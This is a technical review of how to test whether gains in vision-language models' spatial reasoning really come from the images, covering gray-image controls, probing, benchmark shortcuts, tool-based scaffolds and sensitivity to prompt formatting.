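Replacing the image with a blank gray one can test whether a gain depends on the image, just as it can for a score. If a change to a model or its prompt adds as many correct answers with the gray image as with the real one, the gain does not come from the image. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a gain of about 20 percentage points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on questions where the model's activations had seemed to reveal a latent ability.

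### A large gain without a picture

The questions come from ViewSpatial-Bench and are about where one object is relative to another from the camera's viewpoint. Liao and colleagues used the 1,047 questions whose answers lie on a single axis (left or right, above or below, in front or behind). The model chose between the two directions on that axis, so guessing would score 50%.

For each axis they also trained a probe, a small model that predicts a given fact from another model's internal activations. Each probe was a logistic regression on the activations just before Qwen answered. They tested the probes on questions outside the training data.

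| Axis | Questions | Probe | Model, real picture | Model, gray picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 518 | 84.9% | 82.4% | 49.4% |
| Above or below | 376 | 94.1% | 58.5% | 59.6% |
| In front or behind | 153 | 77.2% | 31.4% | 45.1% |

On the vertical axis, the probe recovered the right answer 94% of the time, while the model itself did little better than random guessing. Even a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 63%, because "below" is the more common answer. To strengthen the vertical signal, Liao and colleagues found the 64 neurons in the later layers whose activity best separated "above" from "below", and added an amplified version of their combined signal to the model's activations. Vertical accuracy rose from 58.5% to 79%, and horizontal accuracy barely changed. The same procedure in the early layers had no effect.

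The vertical gain was 20.5 points with the real image and 19.1 with a gray one, a difference of about five questions. Liao and colleagues conclude that they had amplified a default tendency in the model, not helped it use information from the image.

The paper's main text says the researchers chose the signal's strength on separate validation questions, but its appendix says they tuned it on the evaluation questions. Such tuning could inflate both gains, but it would not explain why they are so similar.

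### What the wording gives away

The correct answer is "below" for about 69% of the vertical questions, but the model answers "above" too often. It gets about 99% of the "above" questions right and only 40% of the "below" questions. Always answering "below" would score 69%, so some of the gain could come from the model answering "below" more often.

A preference for "above" can't fully explain these results, though. A model that chose "above" equally often on every question would average 50% across the two kinds of question. This model averages about 70% with or without the picture, so something in the wording must help it tell them apart. The most likely clue is the objects' names, since a lamp is usually above a rug. Newer models may use such clues better. Qwen3-VL-8B averages 94.6% on the vertical questions, and Liao and colleagues class its answers as independent of the picture too.

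The probe may have relied on the same clues, because the activations it received combine information from the picture and the question. A second probe, trained on activations from gray pictures, would show how much of the 94% depends on the photographs.

A gray rectangle is unlike the photographs the model was trained on, so Liao and colleagues also tried black images, random noise, shuffled patches and photographs from other questions. The mismatched photographs are the most convincing control. With them, left-right accuracy fell from 82.6% to 50.7%, while vertical accuracy fell only from 69.8% to 68.6%, with both possible answers weighted equally in each score. Shuffled patches lowered the vertical score to 60.5%, so the five controls agree less closely than the paper suggests.

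### Depth answers that come out backwards

For questions about front and behind, the model scored well below chance with the real picture and closer to chance with a gray one. It apparently used a depth cue in the picture but got the direction backwards. Replacing "front" and "back" with "closer" and "farther" did not help.

The same model answers most depth questions correctly on other benchmarks. It scored 99.5% on What'sUp, which includes questions about whether one object is in front of or behind another, and 72.8% on 3DSRBench questions about which object is closer to the camera. Both scores fell to about 49% with mismatched photographs. Liao and colleagues suggest that the model learned a different convention for front and back from the one ViewSpatial-Bench uses. If so, its low score on that benchmark reflects the difference in convention more than a poor sense of depth.

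A similar pattern appeared in 14 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Except in the weakest models, left-right answers depended on the picture, vertical answers did not, and depth answers were at or below chance. But when asked whether an object was on or under a table, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 99.5% with the correct photographs and 47.6% with mismatched ones. The model can therefore use a picture to judge vertical relations, and fails to do so only for certain kinds of question.

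### From activations to prompts

Liao and colleagues changed the model's activations, not its prompt, so their result is not direct evidence about scaffolds. The control also works for prompts because it requires only the model's answers with and without the change, each with real and gray pictures. A new prompt can shift a model's default answer just as an added signal can. Chain of thought seems to have done this in the MindCube results of Kancheti and colleagues.

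A gain that survives without the image means different things for different scaffolds. A ground-truth map should help even with blank gray pictures, because it contains the layout. If the model draws its own map from gray pictures and improves as much as it does with real ones, the gain cannot come from the map's information about the room. For marks on a photograph, the tester has to decide whether to keep the marks when graying out the rest, because numbers left on a blank background still show where the objects were.

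Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, provide more direct evidence that prompts affect how a model uses spatial information. They asked which quarter of a photograph an object was in and, for each quarter, averaged the activations at the object's name. They then shifted a model's activations from one quarter's average towards another's and checked whether its answer changed to match.

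In all ten models, when the prompt asked for only a letter, the answer followed the push more often than it did after a random push of the same size, by up to about 33 points. The effect almost disappeared in eight models when the prompt said "Let's think step by step", but it was present in all ten when the prompt asked the model to describe where the object was.

This measurement covers only the next token, but a model told to think step by step writes its reasoning before its answer letter. In three models, Wang and Xu repeated the push just before the answer letter, and it again made the intended letter more likely. Step-by-step prompting may therefore delay the effect more than it blocks it. Delay can't explain everything, because the describing prompt also has the model write before it answers. A large effect on the next token also doesn't guarantee a change in accuracy. Janus-Pro-7B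 showed the largest effect with the describing prompt, but pushing its activations while it wrote full replies left its accuracy unchanged.

### What a probe can show

A high probe score shows that a fact can be recovered from the activations, but not that the fact came from the image or that the model can use it.

The score also needs a baseline. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) tests how well probes recover spatial relations from the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. A probe given only an unordered list of the caption's words scored 0.359 on the paper's measure. A probe on the encoder's last layer scored 0.066, and a more flexible one scored 0.086. Neither encoder probe reached the word list's score at any layer. Without that baseline, the small positive scores might look like evidence that the encoder represents the relation.

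In *Sophon*, Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026) removed all clues from object names. Their pictures show the same pattern of dots in red and in blue, with one set shifted, resized or rotated. A typical question is which way the red dots should move to line up with the blue ones. Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 47% to 52%, about chance, while three frontier models scored 77% to 83%.

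Yet probes on the open models' activations at the point where the model answers distinguished left from right with 80% to 86% accuracy. Removing the answer options from the prompt changed this accuracy by less than three points. Since the images contained no familiar objects and the answer options made little difference, the information almost certainly came from the picture. The language models could also do the reasoning, since they scored about 40 points higher when they received the dots' coordinates as text.

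Gazak and colleagues conclude that these models have the spatial information but fail to use it in their answers. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples raised the open models' overall performance to about that of the frontier models. However, training on ordinary x–y grids did not help with questions on polar grids, which locate points by angle and distance from the centre.

Because the improvement required training, it doesn't show that the frozen models had a latent ability. The information was present, but they may have had no way to use it.

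### Counting coloured blocks

BedBench, a benchmark from October 2026, shows an even wider gap between a probe and a model. Its main objects have 10 to 15 blocks and are shown from two opposite sides. One of its thirteen tasks is to count the blocks of each colour, and a single wrong count makes the whole answer wrong. People got 93.3% of these answers right. The best of 16 models got 7.2% right, and Qwen3.5-27B got 3.0%.

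A probe that could weight some image patches more than others recovered the exact counts for 65.0% of objects from the visual tokens that enter Qwen's language model. It was trained on 800 labelled objects. When trained on only 200, it recovered the counts for 28.0%. A simpler probe that used the average of all patches reached only 21.0%, even with 800 training objects. A low probe score may therefore mean only that the probe was too simple or had too few training examples.

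The probe's 65.0% and the frozen model's 3.0% are an uneven comparison, because only the probe was trained on these objects. When the benchmark's developers fine-tuned Qwen's language model on the same 800 objects and left the vision encoder unchanged, it scored 68.6%, close to the probe. The visual tokens evidently contained enough information for the task, but it remains an open question whether any prompt could have made the frozen model use it.

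Splitting the question into twelve, one for each possible colour, helped little across 12 open models. Average accuracy for colours present in the object rose only from 32.5% to 33.2%. The models also reported more blocks in colours that were absent, and no model got a single complete set of counts right.

Changing an example in the prompt helped Qwen more. The original example answer described 28 blocks, far more than any real object had. Replacing it with an 11-block example raised accuracy on the colours present by 10.6 points, though only 5.0% of complete answers were right. If a new scaffold had also included the better example, readers could have mistakenly attributed that gain to the scaffold.

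Changing the picture had a much larger effect. When the same blocks appeared as separate flat tiles, 52.4% of Qwen's complete answers were correct, and in most of the rest it only mistook a single gold block for yellow. So the frozen model could count by colour, but it seems to struggle with the 3D views, where blocks hide one another and the same block can appear in both pictures.

Lighter visual aids had mixed results. Colouring the blocks raised the open models' average accuracy on all five tasks where the developers tried it, by up to 6.8 points. Drawing coordinate axes lowered average accuracy on ten of eleven tasks, mostly by less than two points. Coordinates helped far more on the SPaRC puzzle boards, where the model had to write its answer in coordinates.

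### Answering from its own counts

The fine-tuned version of Qwen had trouble using its new ability to count. It correctly identified the most common colours 35.0% of the time from the pictures, but 74.2% of the time when given its own earlier counts as text without the pictures. When those counts were fully correct, its accuracy was 99.4%.

This works like an output scaffold with two steps, counting and then answering. The second step uses only the counts, which came from the image in the first step. If a tester grayed out the image only at the second step, the whole gain would remain, and the tester might wrongly conclude that it had nothing to do with vision. For the control to work, the gray image has to replace the original from the first step.

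### Reasoning with and without the pictures

BedBench's results can also be used to control for written reasoning. Its "thinking" condition turns on the model's built-in reasoning and adds instructions that break the task into steps. Across the 12 open models, this raised accuracy by about 14 points on two tasks and lowered it by nine points on the task of counting all the blocks. The average change over the 13 tasks was +0.9 points.

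Longer reasoning did not fix the losses. For two of the larger models, raising the reasoning limit from zero to 4,096 tokens cut average accuracy at counting all the blocks from 37.4% to 19.8%. Accuracy at counting the different colours rose from 49.0% to 58.6%, but levelled off after 2,048 tokens.

The developers also tested Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma4-31B and GLM-4.6V-Flash without images. The table gives the average change in these three models' scores with thinking, in percentage points, calculated from the published scores.

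| Task | With pictures | Without pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the object fits in a container | +15.8 | +4.3 |
| Number of different colours | +8.1 | +1.4 |
| Whether the outline is symmetrical | +2.0 | +4.0 |
| Whether a column exceeds a given height | +0.4 | +10.4 |
| Number of visible floors | −4.2 | −11.0 |

Most of the gain on the first two tasks depended on the images, which is good evidence that reasoning helped the models use visual information. Each task has only 100 questions, so the small changes on symmetry could easily be noise.

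The way the models guess helps explain the last two rows. Without pictures or thinking, all three answered "3" to every question about visible floors and scored 43%. Thinking made them vary their answers, which lowered the score. On the question about column height, Qwen always answered no and scored 77%, while the other two always answered yes and scored 23%. Varying the answers to that question raised the average.

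These habits also distort comparisons between models. Removing the pictures lowered Qwen's score on column height by 12.6 points and Gemma's by 60 points. The two models had similar scores with pictures, and most of the difference between the drops comes from which answer each model gave by default without them. The larger drop therefore doesn't show that Gemma relied on the pictures much more.

Changing the question format produced an even more misleading gain. The developers made the question about the total number of blocks multiple choice, with five options, and the third option was always correct. Average accuracy with pictures rose by 39 points, and Gemma scored 100% without pictures by choosing the third option every time.

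Covering part of a picture is a weaker control than removing it. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), three models kept the same answer on 48% to 65% of questions from twelve benchmarks as gray squares covered a quarter, half and then three quarters of the picture. The models may have ignored the picture on those questions, or the uncovered part may have been enough to answer them. With no picture, the models scored 34% to 38%.

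### Shortcuts in VSI-Bench

A model can also exploit patterns that a simple test without pictures doesn't reveal. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, looked for such patterns in VSI-Bench, the room-video benchmark. Over half of its counting questions have the answer "2". A model can often answer questions about an object's size from the object's name. The dishwashers in the benchmark, for example, average 90 centimetres in their longest dimension and hardly vary.

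To see how much a model could gain from these patterns, they fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions made from VSI-Bench's own templates but about different rooms. They then tested it with and without the videos:

| | With video | Without video |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.7% | 25.9% |
| After training | 57.1% | 44.7% |
| Gain | +20.4 | +18.8 |

Almost as large a gain was possible without the videos. The model may still have used them when it had them, but a 20-point improvement on VSI-Bench is weak evidence of better spatial reasoning.

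Their method for finding exploitable questions needs only the benchmark's text. They split the test questions into five groups, trained a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and correct answers of four groups, and had it answer the fifth. They repeated this until every question had a score from a model that had not trained on it. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability the model gives to the correct option, and for numerical ones it reflects how close the estimate is. A question with a high score is likely to be answerable without the video.

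On VSI-Bench, this training raised the text-only model's average score from 24.7% to 42.7%. Comparing the two scores separates what the model already knew from what it learned from patterns in the benchmark. An ordinary test without images can miss those patterns. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored about the same on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions as on MMStar, a benchmark whose designers had removed questions that language models could answer without the images. Training then added 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions and 5.4 on MMStar.

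Brown and colleagues also used a random forest, a simpler model that combines many decision trees, on features such as the type of object and its average size. Designers can use it to see which features matter. For object size, nearly all its predictive power came from the average size of that type of object. Some of the patterns come from questions about the same room, and keeping each room's questions in one group lowered the random forest's overall score from 43.0% to 38.8%.

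A frozen model cannot learn these patterns from the test questions, but a scaffold that made it answer "2" more often would probably still raise its counting score.

Brown and colleagues released a reduced version, VSI-Bench-Debiased, which keeps 2,362 of the 5,130 questions. They removed the rest using hand-written rules for each type of question. On this version, the fine-tuned model's score fell from 44.7% to 32.0% without video and from 57.1% to 48.7% with video. The gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same share of questions at random left it unchanged on average. For several models that had scored lower without video, the gap hardly changed.

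The reduced version also has a different mix of questions, so its scores are not directly comparable with the original ones. The rules removed 86% of the medium-difficulty direction questions but only 2% of the easy ones. They also removed 400 of the 710 questions about relative distance, the kind on which Gemini 1.5 Pro had gained ten points by drawing its own map. Repeating that experiment on the remaining 310, with and without the videos, would show much more clearly whether the map helped the model use the videos.

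## Scaffolds that add tools, stored advice or repeated queries

Some methods leave a VLM's weights unchanged but add other software, such as a program that measures distances in the photographs or one that asks the same question four times and combines the replies. The score then measures the whole system. Graying out the VLM's pictures can still help show how much each part contributes, but the tester also has to track what information the other software received.

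### Exploring a reconstructed room

*From Views to Worlds* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces V2W, a system that lets a VLM move a virtual camera through a 3D copy of the scene. V2W builds this copy before the VLM starts work. Depth Anything 3, a vision model, estimates the depth of every pixel and the position and direction of every camera, and code uses these estimates to place each pixel in 3D space. A small VLM then lists the objects that matter to the question, and a model called SAM 3 outlines these objects in the photographs so that the code can label the matching 3D points.

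The VLM under test receives the photographs, the question and a set of functions. It can turn, move, tilt or zoom the virtual camera, and each action returns a newly rendered picture. It can also request text that names the objects visible from the new viewpoint or describes how one camera is placed relative to another. The prompt requires written reasoning at every turn and allows three function calls before the answer.

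On the jar question, a model could start at the fourth camera, turn left and ask what is visible. If the reconstruction is good, the reply should include the bed sheet. The model has to choose these steps and match the reply to an option, while the software does the hardest parts, which are working out how the photographs fit together and changing the viewpoint.

### Results with frozen models

Tian and colleagues tested five frozen models on MindCube-Tiny. Each cell gives the percentage correct for direct answers, chain of thought and V2W, in that order.

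| Model | Overall | Among | Rotation | Around |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.5 / 29.1 / 43.8 | 32.7 / 27.7 / 43.7 | 35.0 / 31.5 / 35.0 | 38.4 / 30.8 / 51.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.6 / 38.9 / 50.2 | 29.2 / 33.7 / 44.8 | 31.5 / 40.0 / 38.5 | 33.2 / 50.4 / 72.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 42.3 / 45.4 / 59.6 | 38.8 / 41.0 / 60.2 | 42.5 / 49.5 / 49.5 | 50.4 / 52.8 / 66.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.7 / 45.9 / 55.4 | 26.5 / 38.7 / 47.7 | 33.5 / 49.0 / 65.0 | 51.2 / 60.8 / 66.4 |
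| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.3 / – / 61.7 | 45.0 / – / 61.3 | 36.0 / – / 47.0 | 44.8 / – / 74.4 |

Chain of thought is a fairer baseline than direct answering, because V2W's prompt also asks for written reasoning. V2W scored 9.5 to 14.7 points higher overall than chain of thought, several times the sampling margin. Its gains over direct answers are mostly larger, but they include the effect of reasoning. For Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning alone accounts for 8.3 points of the 19.6-point gain over direct answers.

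V2W beat chain of thought on Among and Around questions for all four models with both scores. On Rotation questions, it clearly helped only Qwen3.5-9B. Tian and colleagues suggest that these questions need several well-chosen steps, which frozen models rarely take.

They also tested three of the models with only the rendered pictures or only the text replies:

| Model | Chain of thought | Pictures only | Text only | Both |
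|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.1 | 38.5 | 41.4 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 38.9 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 45.4 | 51.0 | 54.8 | 59.6 |

Text helped more than rendered pictures in every case. Qwen3-VL-8B scored almost the same with pictures alone as with chain of thought. On Around questions, Qwen3-VL-235B scored 50.4% when answering directly, 45.6% with pictures alone and 66.8% with text. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from facts that the software had already converted to text.

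Tian and colleagues credit the gains mainly to active exploration, but their experiments don't separate the effect of choosing where to look from the effect of receiving the information. One test could give the model a fixed sequence of steps with the same number of views and text replies. If it scored about as well, its choices would explain little of the gain. A second test could gray out the original photographs but keep the replies, to show how much the model still gets from the photographs.

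The tools' contribution is harder to isolate when the model is also trained. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on MindCube's training questions raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 34.5% to 74.8% without V2W. With V2W, the same two training stages brought it to 90.8%, close to the human average, so the tools account for 16 of the 56 points gained. On Rotation, the trained model scored 87.5% with the tools and 69.0% without them, which suggests that the reconstructions contained useful information about these questions that the frozen models mostly failed to obtain or use.

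### Writing a program instead

In *pySpatial* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the VLM writes a short Python program before answering. The program can rebuild the scene in 3D, rotate a camera and render the camera's view. The VLM then answers using the original photographs and the program's output. For the question "what is behind me at view 3?", the program turns the third camera 180 degrees and returns a picture.

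Another function describes how the camera moved from one photograph to the next. The code measures the movement from the first camera's point of view, with *d*ₓ to the right and *d*_z forward, and calculates the angle:

*θ* = atan2(*d*ₓ, *d*_z)

It then rounds the angle to one of eight directions. If the second camera is one metre ahead and one metre to the right, *θ* is 45 degrees and the VLM reads "forward-right". Up to this point, the VLM only has to judge that this function would help, without doing any geometry itself.

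On MindCube-Tiny, pySpatial raised GPT-4o from 42.3% to 62.7% and GPT-4.1-mini from 43.3% to 58.2%. The gains on Rotation were again small, at 6.0 and 1.5 points. The paper's chain-of-thought comparison uses MindCube's much weaker 3B model, so it doesn't show how much reasoning alone would have improved the GPT models.

Luo and colleagues also examined about 100 questions by hand and found that the system got 39% of them wrong. In 6% the program was unsuitable, in 13% the reconstruction gave nothing useful, and in 20%, about half the failures, the VLM made an error at the last step, after the software had finished. Counting errors this way is an easy way to find which component caused them, but it doesn't show which components were responsible for the correct answers.

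With GPT-4.1-mini, V2W answered 37 more questions correctly than pySpatial, with 19 more in Rotation and 22 more in Around but four fewer in Among. Tian and colleagues cite V2W's several rounds of exploration and the risk of faulty code in pySpatial as reasons. V2W also uses a newer reconstruction model, but that probably matters little, since putting pySpatial's older one into V2W lowered two Qwen models' scores by only 1.2 and 0.2 points. V2W's object labels from SAM 3 are a more serious confound, because pySpatial has no equivalent.

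VLMs were writing code to help themselves see before pySpatial. *Visual Sketchpad* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o draw on a picture, look at the result and continue. In geometry problems, the model wrote code to add a helpful line to the diagram. On photographs, it called other vision models to draw boxes, outlines or a depth map. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 14.3 points on V\*Bench, a test of small details in large pictures.

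How much of a gain can be credited to the VLM depends on what the tool does. When the VLM adds a line to a triangle, it chooses the line and the plotting program only draws it, much as in MindCube's test with rendered maps. When a depth model colours a photograph by distance, it supplies a measurement that the VLM may have been unable to make. Some cases are harder to classify. GPT-4o's accuracy on maximum-flow problems, which ask how much can pass through a network, rose from 25.0% to 66.3% when it could draw the network with the Python library networkx. The same library can also calculate the maximum flow, so a tester would want to check that the code only drew the network.

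### Taking the photographs away

*Spatial Reasoning with Vision-Language Models in Ego-Centric Multi-View Scenes* (Gholami, Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) is one of the clearest attempts to identify where a scaffold's gains come from. It introduces more than 8,600 questions about driving scenes photographed by five to seven cameras on a car. A typical question asks how far a pedestrian in one view is from a truck in another.

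Ego3D-VLM gives the VLM a text map. A detector finds the objects the question mentions, and a depth model estimates how far away they are. Code converts each object's pixel position and depth into a 3D point and rotates the points from all the cameras into one frame, centred on the car. It also corrects the scale using typical object sizes, such as 1.7 metres for a person. The VLM then receives the coordinates as text.

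The table gives the accuracy of InternVL3-8B on the multiple-choice questions, where chance level is 37.5% and people score 85.3%.

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 43.1% |
| Photographs, with a list of boxes and depths | 51.6% |
| Map without photographs | 53.1% |
| Photographs and map | 60.1% |
| Photographs and ground-truth map | 79.4% |

The VLM scored ten points higher with the map alone than with the photographs alone. Adding the photographs to the map raised the score by another seven points. Gholami and colleagues explain that a model given the photographs as well can ignore objects the detector found by mistake and cope when the detector misses one. So the VLM's own vision contributed to the score, but less than the other software did.

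The results don't include a test of InternVL3-8B with neither map nor photographs. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 53.8% when given the questions without pictures, only five points lower than with them. If InternVL3-8B could also score well above chance from the wording alone, the map would account for less of its score than the table suggests.

In the second row, the VLM gets a list of the detector's and depth model's measurements but has to combine the camera views itself. Having the software put the objects into one coordinate frame and correct the scale added 8.5 points. The last row shows that the tools' errors lowered the score by about 19 points. Even with correct coordinates, the model missed a fifth of the questions, so its own reasoning also limited the score.

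### Keeping the call but removing the result

A tool call can help even if the tool returns nothing, because the model has to write down where to look and why. Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* by training two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to call tools such as cropping and zooming. One version received the resulting images, while the other received only a short text notice that the system had skipped the image.

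With 65,000 training examples, the version without returned pictures scored 1.4 points higher on average across six benchmarks, so the pictures explain little of the gain from training. They may matter more in systems such as V2W, whose replies include camera positions and objects seen from new angles, whereas a crop shows only what the original picture already contained. If V2W's gain survived the same substitution, most of it would have to come from planning and written reasoning, not from the 3D reconstruction.

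The substitution is harder to interpret for frozen models. Shao and colleagues trained the second version with the notice so that it never learned to expect a picture. A frozen model could lose accuracy just because the notice is unfamiliar. Running with tools can also lower a frozen model's accuracy. Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 154 of V\*Bench's 191 questions correctly without tools, but only 120 with them.

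Recent frozen models gain very different amounts from the same tools. *SpatialCLI* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave several models tools for finding objects, outlining them, measuring depth and estimating direction or camera movement. On MindCube, the tools raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 29.3% to 47.2% and Qwen3.5-397B from 49.3% to 67.6%, but GPT-5.6 Sol only from 70.3% to 72.1%. On the paper's own benchmark, built around the same four skills, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 24 points. A strong model may therefore gain little on MindCube because it can already do what the tools offer there, or because its remaining errors lie elsewhere, rather than because it can't use the tools.

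The choice of tools also mattered, as Qwen3-VL-8B scored only 35.2% and 30.5% on MindCube with two other collections of spatial tools. Zhou and colleagues also trained the model on explanations derived from its own successful tool use. It then scored 84.6% with the tools and kept most of the improvement without them, scoring 73.8%.

### Asking about flipped pictures and reversed questions

*INTCORT* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) queries the VLM several times without adding any measurements. It asks about the original picture, a copy flipped left to right and a copy flipped upside down. If the question concerns two objects, a fourth query reverses it, so that "where is the mug in relation to the knife?" becomes "where is the knife in relation to the mug?" Code then converts the replies to fit the original picture and question, so an answer of "left" to the reversed question counts as "right".

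Each reply carries a weight, the probability that the model gave to the words for the direction. If the direction takes several tokens, the least probable one sets the weight. The code adds up the weights for each direction and chooses the largest total:

*A*(*ℓ*) = sum of the weights of all replies that translate to *ℓ*

This is a weighted vote, so the most confident reply can lose. Suppose the reply for the original picture is "right" with a weight of 0.7, and the replies to the other three queries translate to "left" with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. "Left" wins by 1.2 to 0.7.

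Sun and colleagues report an average improvement of 10.01% for five models on seven benchmarks. This appears to be a relative change, since the relative gains in their results table average 10.0%, while the absolute gains average 5.65 percentage points. Qwen-VL-Chat, the oldest model, gained 8.2 points on average, and Qwen3-VL-8B gained 3.6. A sixth model, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, gained 5.0 points but is not included in the 10.01% figure.

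INTCORT uses more compute than the direct baseline. It makes up to four VLM queries and runs a small language model to decide whether the question is spatial, while the baseline makes one query. A fairer comparison would sample four replies to the original question and combine them with the same weights. Any advantage INTCORT still had would come from the flips and the reversal.

In support of the method, Sun and colleagues show that for 130 of the 141 questions Qwen2-VL-7B had answered wrongly, at least one of three changed versions led to the right answer. This is weaker evidence of a latent ability than it seems, because the model had three more tries at each question. Three random guesses would include the right answer 87.5% of the time with two possible answers and 58% of the time with four. The changed versions may also have spoiled initially correct answers. The improvement in accuracy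 is better evidence because it reflects both effects.

The VLM makes all the spatial judgements in INTCORT, because the code only flips pictures, translates replies and adds votes. Part of the gain may come from cancelling the model's bias towards one answer. If a model tends to say "left" whatever the picture shows, its reply to the flipped picture translates to "right", and the two votes offset each other. Evidence from the picture can then decide the result. Repeating all the queries with gray pictures would show how much accuracy comes from bias and wording alone.

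### Advice written from earlier attempts

*SpatialSkill* (Zuo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a frozen VLM a manual of rules developed for CityCube, a benchmark that combines aerial and street-level views of cities. The VLM first answers questions from the benchmark's 4,494-question training set. A second frozen model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compares these attempts with reference reasoning supplied for the questions and proposes rules for the manual. Although no weights change, the system learns from worked examples of the same kind as the test questions.

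Each proposed rule must be supported by the pictures and require only steps that the VLM can carry out. The model that wrote the rules also makes these judgements, so they are not independent tests. The system then tries the revised manual on 200 other training questions and rejects it if the score falls too far below the best so far. This trial blocked 14 revisions for Qwen3.5-4B, the worst of which had lowered the score by nine points. With only 200 questions, though, it can't reliably detect a rule that lowers the score by only a point or two.

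The system also uses the 200 questions to choose, for each of five question categories, whether to include the manual and whether to ask for chain of thought. During the test, it gets each question's category from the benchmark's labels.

| Model | Direct answer | With SpatialSkill | Extra correct of 528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 47.16% | 52.08% | 26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.55% | 57.58% | 16 |
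| Gemma-3-4B | 49.24% | 51.89% | 14 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 53.79% | 56.82% | 16 |

These net gains combine many changes in both directions. For Qwen3.5-4B, SpatialSkill corrected 87 wrong answers and spoiled 61 right ones. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. For Gemma-3-4B, it corrected 70 and spoiled 56, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. All four models improved, which makes a real effect more likely, but its size is uncertain.

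Chain of thought without the manual brought Qwen3.5-4B to 49.62%, half the gain it made with SpatialSkill. Removing both checks on new rules lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score from 52.08% to 50.19%, a difference of ten questions, compared with five for Gemma-3-4B. These differences are consistent with the checks helping, but they are too small to confirm it.

At test time, only the VLM processes the images. The outside system supplies a manual of general advice and chooses whether to prompt for a direct answer or chain of thought. A tester could separate the effects of these two contributions by keeping the choice of prompt but leaving out the manual. Another useful control would be a manual of the same length with advice unrelated to space, because lengthening a prompt can change a model's answers regardless of what is added.

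Results with borrowed manuals make this second control more important. Qwen3.5-4B scored 53.98% with the manual and prompt choices developed for Gemma-3-4B, higher than with its own. The advice may be broadly useful, or its exact content may matter little. On 1,000 questions from MMSI-Bench, a different spatial benchmark, the CityCube manuals raised GPT-5.6-luna from 34.3% to 38.4% and Qwen3.5-4B from 29.3% to 31.3%. The advice therefore helps beyond CityCube's question templates, at least for GPT-5.6-luna.

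## How to compare prompts fairly

Qwen3.5-4B scored higher with a manual developed for another model than with its own, so perhaps any long insert would have helped it. The manual's length is an example of a prompt confound, a difference between two prompts, other than the scaffold under test, that could change the score. Researchers can rule out most confounds by running extra conditions. To compare one scaffold with a direct answer, a tester could follow these steps:

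1. Set aside some scenes for development. Write and choose all the prompts on these scenes, and leave them out of the test.
2. Write down the main comparison, the scoring rules and the number of test questions before running anything.
3. Run the direct-answer prompt twice on the test questions, to see how far the score moves when nothing has changed.
4. Run the scaffold and its matched controls on the same questions, with the same software and image size. Save every reply.
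5. Count how many answers went from wrong to right and from right to wrong, and calculate the uncertainty by scene.
6. Repeat the direct prompt and the scaffold with gray images.

The third step requires one extra run, and it might have exposed the unexplained five-point gap between MindCube's two baselines. *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) ran open models three times on MMStar and found a standard deviation below 0.3 points. A gap of several points between identical conditions therefore suggests that something in the set-up has changed.

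### How far neutral changes move a score

Text-only models can be very sensitive to formatting. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only details such as capital letters, spacing and punctuation. Across 53 tasks, the median gap between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 points, and in one case LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by 76 points. Sometimes one model was significantly better than another with one format but significantly worse with a different format.

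VLMs have the same weakness. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) wrote multiple-choice questions about images in 48 equivalent formats. They varied the option labels (such as A, a, 1 or I), the punctuation around each label and the separator between options. They also rotated the options so that a preference for one position could not explain the results. The table gives accuracy on V\*Bench.

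| Model | Worst format | Average | Best format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.65% | 77.44% | 81.71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 78.85% | 80.52% | 81.54% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 32.31% | 34.41% | 36.25% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 41.78% | 45.09% | 47.65% |
| GPT-5.2-nano | 57.21% | 59.70% | 61.41% |
| GPT-5.2-mini | 67.61% | 70.05% | 71.81% |

For five of the six models, the gap between the best and worst of 48 prompt formats is larger than the largest gain in MindCube's main table, 3.6 points. Two formats picked at random would usually differ by less than that gap.

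Part of the cause is how the tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which has nothing to do with images. Some tokenizers split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the model has to answer with the token "A", which never appeared by itself in the options. Gemma 3's tokenizer always kept the label separate, and the model's accuracy varied least of the seven in the main study.

Ismithdeen and colleagues varied the instructions instead. They gave ten models up to 61 prompts, including some with misspellings, threats of a penalty for mistakes, or instructions to act as a careless student. Accuracy deviated by up to 15%. On MMStar, GPT-4o scored 53.5% with the simplest prompt and averaged 55.5% across the prompts, excluding the highest and lowest tenth of scores, so switching from the simplest prompt to a typical alternative would have looked like a two-point improvement. InternVL2.5-1B did unusually well with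 the simplest prompt, scoring 50.0% against an average of 43.6%.

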